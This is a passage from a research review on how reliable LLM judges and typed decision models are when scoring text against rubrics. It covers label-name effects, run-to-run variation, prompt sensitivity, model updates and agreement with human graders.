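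False positives distort comparisons between generators too. If a second generator gives dangerous advice in 4% of its replies, the scorer flags 8.4%, so a doubling of the true rate looks like an increase of about a quarter. A third generator might give dangerous advice in only 2% of its replies but write in a style that raises the false-positive rate to 8%. The scorer would then flag 9.6% of its replies, the highest rate of the three. Researchers can correct the reported rates if they measure the scorer's errors against human labels, but in this case they would have to measure those errors separately for each generator.

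### Ordered scales

For scales with ordered levels, Deußer and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the expected level and human ratings. The last column gives Jev's average distance from the human rating.

| What the scorer rates | Jev | Qwen | Gemma | Jev's mean error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.814 | 0.56 |
| Toxicity of a statement | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.780 | 0.57 |
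| Coherence of a summary | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.515 | 0.61 |
| Fluency of a summary | 0.495 | 0.412 | 0.352 | 1.77 |
| Verbosity of a reply | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.541 | 0.53 |
| Helpfulness of a reply | 0.399 | 0.431 | 0.355 | 1.18 |
| Correctness of a reply | 0.369 | 0.372 | 0.365 | 1.18 |
| Coherence of a reply | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.49 |

Jev's correlation fell from 0.89 for sentence similarity to an average of 0.554 across four qualities of summaries, and to 0.369 for the correctness of replies. The summary correlations were calculated only among summaries of the same article, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, all three models did much worse at judging generated text than at judging similarity or toxicity. A scorer can recognize a verbose reply from its surface features, but has to check the content to judge whether the reply is correct.

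A higher correlation does not always mean a lower error. Jev's error on the fluency of summaries was large partly because it gave lower ratings than the experts did, an offset that does not affect rank correlation. For the coherence of replies, both the correlation and the error were the lowest in the table. This can happen when human graders give nearly all texts the same rating, which leaves little real variation to rank.

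Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, found similar correlations for Jev of 0.365 for humour, 0.448 for helpfulness and 0.384 for the relevance of summaries. They chose half of their texts from cases on which human graders disagreed more, which probably lowered the figures. Perplexity's Decider had a much higher correlation than Jev on helpfulness (0.581) but a lower one on summaries.

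Adding levels to a scale does not necessarily produce finer scores. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, tested nine decision models, including Jev, on 36 datasets with ordered labels and four with unordered ones. They measured how many levels a model effectively used:

effective levels = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of texts that the model puts at level k. A model that uses five levels equally often has 5 effective levels. One that puts 60% of texts at one level and 10% at each of the others has 3.4. On ordered scales, the models' effective levels averaged 60–76% of those in the reference labels, against 87–102% for unordered labels. The problem grew when Gao and colleagues divided the same scale into more levels. On a 14-level toxicity scale with about equally many texts at each level, Jev assigned 66% of the texts to a single level.

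The most probable level was usually one of a few, but most of the models still spread probability over many levels. This is another reason to use the expected level.

Each level's description also needs to make sense on its own. According to TypeSafe's documentation, as reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a Score question evaluates each level separately, without showing the model the level's number or the neighbouring levels. A description such as "somewhat better than the level below" would therefore give Jev almost no information. Even so, Score was more accurate than Choice on all four sets of ordered criteria where the two clearly differed.

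### Option names and definitions

In a Choice question, each option has a short name and a definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the definition alone determines the answer, as a developer may assume. They tested Jev and two open decision models, Laya and Open-Jev. In one task, the models decided whether a person should review the record of an AI agent's work. Normally "no" was defined as "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" as "A human should inspect this run". The researchers then swapped the two definitions and left everything else unchanged. A model that follows the definitions should make the same underlying decision but return the other name.

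The table shows how often the underlying decision changed instead. Laya and Jev answered 1,200 questions, and Open-Jev answered 1,800.

| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| true / false | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| present / absent | 47.8% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| positive / negative | 48.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

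When Sun and colleagues sent Jev identical requests twice, at most 1.3% of its decisions changed, so random variation explains very little of the effect. With "yes" and "no", the swap lowered Laya's AUROC from 0.938 to 0.232. This means Laya ranked most pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

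Few real rubrics attach a definition to the opposite name, so these figures don't predict error rates in ordinary use. But milder conflicts between a label's name and its definition are easy to create. A medical rubric might define "complete" as "tells the patient when to seek further help". A scorer that follows the everyday meaning of "complete" could pass a long, detailed reply that leaves this out. The same could happen with "helpful", "safe" or "empathetic" whenever a rubric gives the word a special meaning, and the resulting scores could be reliable without being valid.

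Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, traced the effect in some open models to the format of their input. Laya's software writes each option as its name followed by its definition, while VON, another open decision model, receives only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, its answers no longer depended on them. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to VON's input, its accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 85% to 23%. Ordinary language models also favoured names over definitions, so the effect does not come from the output format of decision models. Its cause in Jev remains unknown.

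Label names can help as well as mislead, as they did with Yin and colleagues' entailment classifier. On ordinary classification tasks, Laya was as accurate with label names alone as with names and definitions.

Sun and colleagues propose that developers either use neutral names and put the whole meaning in the definitions, or train the model with randomly changing names so that it learns to rely on the definitions. They did not test either approach as a remedy. Other results suggest that neutral names help only in some cases. Azizi and colleagues found that neutral names raised Laya's accuracy from 74% to 89% when only the definition stated the rule, but lowered it from 85% to 80% on ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues found that replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56% to 28% on questions with three to sixteen options.

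Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice, with different label names but the same definitions, and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities differ by more than they do between identical requests, the names are affecting the score. This check needs no human labels. It can't be used for Score questions, and neither can neutral names, because the description of each level is also its name.

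### Consistency between related questions

Rewording a criterion can change a score even when the score should logically stay the same. Li, He and Li tested this in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked Jev whether the label was X, whether it was not X, whether it was one of the other two, and which of the three applied.

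The probabilities of "X" and "not X" should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. Most of the inconsistency arose in uncertain cases. The average error was 0.142 when Jev's probability for "X" was between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's error was 0.293 with next-token probabilities and 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out. With next-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The open decision models that Azizi and colleagues tested did even worse, with accuracy below chance on negated questions, as if the negation were not there.

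When Li and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each of the three labels, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. A single Choice question therefore avoids over-counting when a rubric classifies replies as answers, refusals or requests for clarification. For the same label, the yes/no probability differed from the Choice probability by 0.09 on average, so a threshold that works for one form of question may not work for another. Researchers who compare generators should also keep the wording fixed, since "uses jargon" and "avoids jargon" may not give opposite results.

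### Languages other than English

TypeSafe describes English as Jev's primary language. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev a reading-comprehension test in 122 language varieties. Its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 91.1% in the median variety, but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, where guessing would give 25%. When Jev sorted texts into seven topics, its accuracy in Santali was 19.6%, close to chance. A lower score for text in such a language may therefore reflect the scorer's low accuracy in that language.

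*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 systems on 43 tasks, mostly in Arabic. Jev 1.14.0 came sixth with an average of 69.2 out of 100, behind Gemma-4-31B with 71.8. The average combines different measures, and Jev's scores varied widely by type of task. It scored 82.0 on knowledge questions, 52.0 on a group of tasks with labels that range from coarse to fine, and 48.1 on texts originally written in dialect.

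Elsafty and colleagues measured the effect of dialect by comparing versions of the same content in Modern Standard Arabic and in regional dialects. Jev's accuracy on broad topics was 0.35 percentage points lower in dialect, a difference that could be due to chance. On customers' banking requests in Palestinian Arabic, its accuracy was 7.94 points lower, compared with 4.39 points lower for Gemma-4-31B. Unfamiliar wording may reduce accuracy more for fine distinctions between banking requests than for broad topics, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

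### Replacing trained classifiers

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested whether prompting can replace a trained classifier by substituting Jev for the models in 24 published papers. They kept each paper's label definitions and success measure, and reused or reconstructed its test data. With no labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting scores up to half a point lower as matches. It did so on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. Against methods that had learned from the paper's own labels, it succeeded on only 4 of 38 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the papers because they expected them to be hard, so these success rates may be lower than they would be for a random sample of papers.

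The most common reason for falling short, assigned to 18 of 34 test sets, was an annotation rule that the label's name does not express. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Writing such rules into the questions improved results by only 2.5 points on average. The annotators' standard may be hard to state in a few sentences, or the missing rules may explain only part of the gap.

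In one of the papers, Jev did especially badly at scoring student essays against a rubric. Its quadratic-weighted kappa with the human graders was 0.21, compared with 0.69 for the trained model and 0.30 for a prompted language model. Šuppa and Kopčan then used 500 human-labelled training examples, plus a validation set, to search for better questions and fit a simple statistical model to Jev's answers. This raised the kappas for content, organisation and language to 0.64, 0.62 and 0.57. The results for content and language were close to the published ones (0.63 and 0.59), but the result for organisation was still well below the published 0.77.

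Across 13 such tests, the same method closed a median of 72% of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the original methods. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on the same labels closed 97%. The search for better questions cost a median of $1.66 per test, but it needed between 876 and 1,500 labelled texts in total.

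## Does the same text get the same score twice?

A text's score can change when the same scorer runs again, when the answer options appear in a different order, or when someone rewords the prompt. It can also change with the text's layout or length, or when a company updates the model. Researchers test each cause by changing only that factor and rescoring the same texts. They also need to rerun the scorer with nothing changed, to see how much the scores vary anyway.

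### Repeated runs

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable token, so an LLM judge should give the same text the same verdict every time.

The same text may get different scores, even from the same model with the same settings. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used four language models as judges to compare ten models' answers with a reference answer, ten times each, at a temperature of 0 and with the model version fixed. On the 500 questions of the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were concentrated in a few close cases. In the cases where Gemini changed its verdict at least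 once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Ayyagari suspects that the cause is how cloud services run models, but did not isolate it. A server processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting small differences in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

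Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found GPT-4.1 much less stable, also at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed version. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and another model to 500 prompts from a later version of Arena-Hard. In three runs on the same day, GPT-4.1 mini's overall score was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, yet two runs gave different outcomes (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved against it, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

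The two models in Yorke's test were almost evenly matched, which probably explains part of the difference from Ayyagari's results. Prompts that GPT-4.1 had scored as exact ties changed outcome 43% of the time, while those with the clearest preferences changed about 5% of the time. An average over hundreds of texts can therefore be stable even when individual verdicts change. Rankings may still vary when the average is stable. On a leaderboard of 28 models, the three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th.

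Scores vary more between runs at higher temperatures. Sunkavalli scored essays at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated part of the scoring at 0. The higher temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Jev seems to vary little. In Sun and colleagues' test, at most 1.3% of its decisions changed between identical requests.

### Consistent scores that people disagree with

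*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) measured both repeatability and agreement with people on the same texts. A small GPT-2 model wrote three responses to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two language models small enough to run on a local computer scored each response three times with one rubric.

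| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean distance from the average human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Offset | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but agreed less with the human graders. On mathematics, its correlation with them was only 0.03. Disagreement among the graders can't explain this, because the average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.967. That is unusually high for open-ended text. In Sunkavalli's study, pairs of trained raters scoring English school essays had correlations of 0.62–0.77. GPT-2's mistakes may have been obvious to people, which would mean the judges failed at an easy task. Both judges are old and small, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

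### Order of options and criteria

The order of the options also affects judges that write out their verdicts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models by listing the levels of a five-point scale in ten orders, so that every level appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each of the two close to 20% of the time.

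Xu and colleagues also ranked four models' answers to each question, once with scores from the usual order and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top answer differed on 15–41% of questions, depending on the judge and dataset. Telling the judges to ignore the order reduced the bias by only 1%, while adding two worked reference examples reduced it by about a third.

When one prompt asks about several criteria, their order also affects the scores. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list, and the largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Rao and Callison-Burch's software avoids this by sending each criterion in a separate request. It also shuffles the answer options by default. Shuffling stops a position from favouring the same level on every text, but each text still gets only one order, so the bias becomes random error in individual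 scores. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned shuffling off, accuracy fell by 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points for two judges and rose by 4.6 for a third. They ran each set-up only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

When a judge compares two texts, the usual test is to swap their order. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of those from the stronger MiniMax-M2.7. These rates include any verdicts that would have changed if the judge had been rerun with the texts in the same order.

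### Wording and layout of the prompt

Researchers test how the wording of instructions affects scores by having the judge score the same texts under different instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses three small edits: typing errors, extra line breaks, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives. It treats a full rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. This is reasonable for a team that always uses one prompt, but two teams may report "helpfulness" scores from differently worded prompts, and readers will compare them.

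Yorke tested larger changes to the prompt and subtracted the instability that reruns alone would produce. The third column below shows the average of the rerun rates for the original and changed prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Outcomes that changed | Expected from reruns | Excess | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
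| Puts accuracy before other qualities | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Asks for a verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

The first two changes barely moved the overall score, and rerunning the same prompt would have changed most of the affected outcomes anyway. The third had a large effect, although that prompt also left out other instructions, such as checking the answers for errors. GPT-4.1 was much more repeatable with that prompt, and only 5.6% of outcomes changed between reruns. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the model distinguished between answers less often.

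*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, reports a similar contrast. Qwen3-32B's overall alignment score varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures, but by more than 5 points across prompt formats. The format effect did not carry over uniformly to a second judge-generator pair. The paper treats 0.6 points as an upper limit on variation between runs, but Yorke's results show that a stable overall score does not limit how many individual verdicts change.

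Rewording the rubric can also change which judges are stricter. Sunkavalli had eleven judges score essays with the original rubric and a paraphrase, and ranked the judges by offset each time. About 5% of pairs of judges swapped order with the Portuguese rubric, and about 22% with the English one.

### Changes to the text that leave its content alone

The Judge Reliability Harness, free software that the research organisation RAND released in February 2026, automates tests of this kind. It takes texts with known scores, has a language model alter them, and lets a person approve or correct the results. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe these tests:

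- **Layout:** add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces, or indent lines.
- **Wording and length:** paraphrase the text, lengthen it or shorten it without changing its content.
- **Repetition:** submit identical copies.
- **Reversed label:** rewrite the text so that it deserves the opposite verdict.
- **Ordered levels:** write new texts that deserve each level on the scale.
- **Agent transcripts:** edit a record of an AI agent's work so that it breaks or meets the rubric.

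The last three check that the score changes when it should. Without them, a scorer that gave every text the same score would pass.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. Judges give yes/no verdicts on harmful content in HarmBench and on risks to national security and public safety in FORTRESS. AgentHarm contains records of agents given harmful tasks. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over all four.

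| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer text | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter text | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Reversed label | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Ordered levels | 68.0% | – | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, which holds for PERSUADE and HarmBench but not for FORTRESS. Their figures also mix inconsistency with inaccuracy, because a judge fails a test whenever it misses the expected score, even if it would have given the unaltered text the same wrong score. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score less often on identical copies than on texts with altered layout, so the low layout result is not evidence that layout caused the errors. A cleaner test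 would compare each altered text's score with the score the same judge gave the original.

Each test also used only about ten texts. If a judge passes six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so the results are too imprecise to rank the judges. No judge did best on all the benchmarks, though Llama, the cheapest, had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS.

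For AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Opus recognised 11 of the 16 transcripts edited to break the rubric, and the other three judges recognised 14 each. Of the 16 transcripts edited to meet the rubric, Gemini identified 12 correctly and the other judges 15 each.

### Model updates

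A model's name may refer to one fixed version, or it may be an alias that the provider can redirect to a new version. A researcher can check for changes by scoring the same texts at regular intervals.

Switching to a newer version of a model can change scores substantially. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, and the average score shifted in every case. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points out of 1,000, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' writing would appear to have become much worse even if it hadn't changed. Rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

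A new version of a model may also stop distinguishing between texts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so most of its top 30% must have depended on how the software broke ties.

Unannounced model updates are harder to establish. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how strongly an adapting AI agent's preferences become coupled to those of its evaluator. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the coupling was strong in May 2026 but absent from all eight repetitions in June, although the protocol and the dated model name were the same. The paper infers that OpenAI changed the model without notice. This is a single case, and a change in the software that serves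 the model might have produced the same result.

In a counterexample from Yorke's data, GPT-4.1 judged the same answers in May and August 2026 under an undated name, and 19.3% of outcomes changed. With a fixed version, 21.2% changed between runs on a single day, so the change from May to August is not evidence that the model was updated.

### Averaging over runs and wordings

Averaging several scores reduces only the kinds of error that vary among them. Suppose that the variance in scores is 0.50 between texts, 0.15 between wordings of the prompt and 0.10 between runs. If the errors are independent and a researcher uses w wordings with r runs of each, the reliability of the average is

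reliability = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15/w + 0.10/(w × r))

| Scores averaged | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10) | 0.67 |
| Five runs of one wording | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.02) | 0.75 |
| Five wordings, one run each | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.03 + 0.02) | 0.91 |

The last two options both need five scores per text, but repeating a run does not remove the error due to wording. Even with unlimited runs of one wording, reliability could not exceed 0.50/0.65, or 0.77.

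Part of the wording error may shift every text's score by the same amount, which does not affect comparisons between texts scored with the same wording. Reliability also depends on how much the researcher's chosen texts differ. If the variance between texts were 0.20 instead of 0.50, the same scorer's reliability for one score would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72%, but its reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality.

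To estimate these variances, a researcher has to vary the wording and repeat each wording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that noise cannot be measured from one run per condition, and uses three runs. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, even three wordings give only an imprecise estimate of the variance between wordings, so several are necessary.

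Xu and colleagues' experiment on the order of options shows the same pattern in real scores. Averaging over ten different orders improved the judges' correlation with human ratings. Ten runs of a single order gave only 8% of that improvement, while three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%.

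## How closely do rubric scores agree with human graders?

The best LLM judges match human labels on about 85–95% of verdicts when the criteria are clear yes/no questions. Agreement is lower on scales and on questions of interpretation, where people also disagree more with one another. Studies use different statistics and different human labels, which may be one person's verdict, an average or majority, or a final verdict reached by reviewing disagreements. The choice of label can make the same judge look better or worse than people.

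### Yes/no criteria

Most rubric criteria in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. OpenAI used these 34 to compare its scorer, GPT-4.1, with physicians, who had given 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 responses. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses and got 0.707.

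If half of the criteria are met and a scorer's false positives and false negatives are equally common, macro-F1 equals the share of matching verdicts. A score of 0.71 then means about seven matches in ten, compared with five for coin flips. The physicians did not agree much more often with each other. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on the physicians' verdicts for 52 of the original conversations. The judges' macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.667–0.674, compared with 0.728 for the physicians against one another.

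OpenAI's check also covers only the consensus criteria, which leaves out most of the benchmark. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85% were instead specific to one conversation.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on much longer texts. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 yes/no items. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. A hired team and an internal group each labelled every item without seeing the other's labels or any judge's verdict. They agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The table shows the balanced accuracy (%) of both human groups and some of the 18 judges against the final labels.

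| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Hired team | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |

On each task, the best judge's score fell between those of the two human groups. The comparison slightly favours the humans because their labels helped determine the final labels.

Even a judge with a balanced accuracy near 90% can give many wrong "not met" verdicts. In the coding records, 698 of the 843 criteria were met. A judge that was right on 89.4% of both kinds would correctly mark about 130 of the 145 unmet criteria as "not met", but would also mark 74 of the met criteria that way. More than a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong.

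Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two main kinds of error. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence. In a simplified example, the criterion is that an agent must not disclose its hidden instructions. The agent refuses to paste a secret key but reveals the hidden rule that forbids it, and the judge passes the response because the key stayed secret. In other cases, judges added requirements that were not in the criterion, such as particular wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made errors on different items, with an average overlap of 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. This suggests that many errors came from the individual judge and not from criteria that were hard for every model.

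### Scores on a scale

*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026) compared ChatGPT with two instructors on 930 written answers from courses in prompt engineering, Photoshop design and AI video production. All three graders used the same five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. The study measured agreement with a form of the intraclass correlation that is not affected by constant differences in strictness. The correlation is 1 when two graders' scores match perfectly apart from such a difference, and about 0 when the scores are unrelated.

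For total scores out of 15, the intraclass correlation was 0.82 between the two instructors, and 0.70 and 0.77 between ChatGPT and each of them. ChatGPT's mean score was almost the same as the instructors', but its scores for individual answers differed from the instructors' average by a mean of 1.6 points. About 95% of the differences should fall between −4.2 and +4.0 points, so an answer that the instructors gave 10 could plausibly get anything from 6 to 14 from ChatGPT.

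The study then fitted a linear correction for each course on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.22 points, but the intraclass correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. A linear correction can fix scores that are too high, too low or too spread out, but not scores that put answers within a course in the wrong order.

ChatGPT agreed with the instructors' average better than the instructors agreed with each other on each of the five criteria, but less well on the total score. This may be because the instructors' errors on separate criteria were mostly random and partly cancelled out in the sum, whereas ChatGPT tended to overrate or underrate an answer on several criteria at once.

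Interpretation is harder to score. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to state in one sentence what a speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, scored all 3,560 sentences. People rated 60 of them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters per sentence. The intraclass correlation was only 0.49–0.55 for a single rater and 0.74–0.78 for the average of three.

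The largest disagreements between the judge and human graders went in both directions. One excerpt began "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information the speaker had not stated. Another excerpt contained little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model interpreted as describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that interpretation 5, and people gave it an average of 2.22.

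Some of this disagreement comes from the judge and the human raters using different criteria. The judge used ready-made definitions from Amazon's evaluation service, in which "faithfulness" means staying grounded in the provided context. The human raters used a rubric to assess whether the sentence captured the speaker's intended meaning. The study can't show how well the judge would have done with the human rubric.

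### Why the figures differ

Published agreement figures are often based on criteria that researchers selected for clarity. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, excludes tasks that depend on subjective preference and requires every criterion to be unambiguously true or false. Agreement on such criteria does not show how a judge would handle the excluded ones.

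Even a small judge can agree well with human graders on clear criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B to check 664 rubric items on models' reasoning, and the model's judgments matched the labels of two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.76). Agreement was lower, at 80.7%, on which reasoning step each item concerned.

Long texts probably make judging harder, because the evidence may be scattered over dozens of steps. All but one of the 18 judges in RuVerBench did worse on coding records than on the much shorter research reports. The exception, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was close to chance on the research reports. But the questions also differ between the two sets, so length may not be the only cause. The type of question matters even within research reports, where GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 95.1% on format questions and 86.4%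 on logic questions.

Agreement on single verdicts also differs from agreement on total scores. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians judge whether responses to 77 conversations met 997 criteria, and a group that included physicians settled the disagreements. Measured against the final labels, Qwen3.8-27B had a macro-F1 of 0.851 and GPT-6.1-Sol had 0.795. The gap between the models was larger for whole-response scores, where 1 means all the available points. Qwen's scores were 0.05 too low on average, and GPT's were 0.22 too low. GPT's errors mostly lowered the score, so they accumulated in the total instead of partly cancelling as errors in opposite directions do.

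Rankings of generators average over even more verdicts. Suppose that generator A meets 60% of its criteria and generator B meets 50%. A scorer that judges met and unmet criteria with 85% accuracy each would report 57% for A and 50% for B, which narrows the gap but keeps the order correct. If B's style leads the scorer to pass 30% of its unmet criteria instead of 15%, B's reported rate rises to 57.5% and B overtakes A, even though the scorer still gets 81% of all verdicts right.

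A ranking of a few generators is also weak evidence about the judge. These are the ranks from Han and colleagues' study:

| Generator | Human rank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank sum to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.60. With only five generators, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 28% of the time. Han and colleagues suggest using the judge to eliminate weak models, since both rankings have the same bottom two. However, one of those two, Gemini, often broke off mid-sentence, which is easy to detect.

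Such correlations can be misleading. The judge's coherence scores had the highest correlation with the overall human ranking (0.67), even though the judge hardly distinguished between sentences, giving the maximum score to 59 of the 60 that people rated.

### Blind grading and endorsement

In all these studies, people graded the texts themselves. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to review an LLM judge's work. Five annotators with research experience read ten AI-written research reports, together with the judge's score and reasoning on each of 254 criteria, and marked each score and its reasoning as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of the 1,270 marks, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable".

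Having annotators review a judge's score and its explanation is a much easier test for the judge to pass than comparing its score with blind grades. An annotator who has seen a plausible argument for a score may not look for evidence against it, especially in a long report. If the judge overlooked a missing section, the annotator has to notice the omission independently.

"Reasonable" is also a looser standard than "the score I would have given". Suppose an annotator would give two reports 7 out of 10 and considers anything from 6 to 8 reasonable. One judge gives the reports 8 and 6, and another gives them 6 and 8. The annotator would call all four scores reasonable, even though the judges rank the reports in opposite orders.

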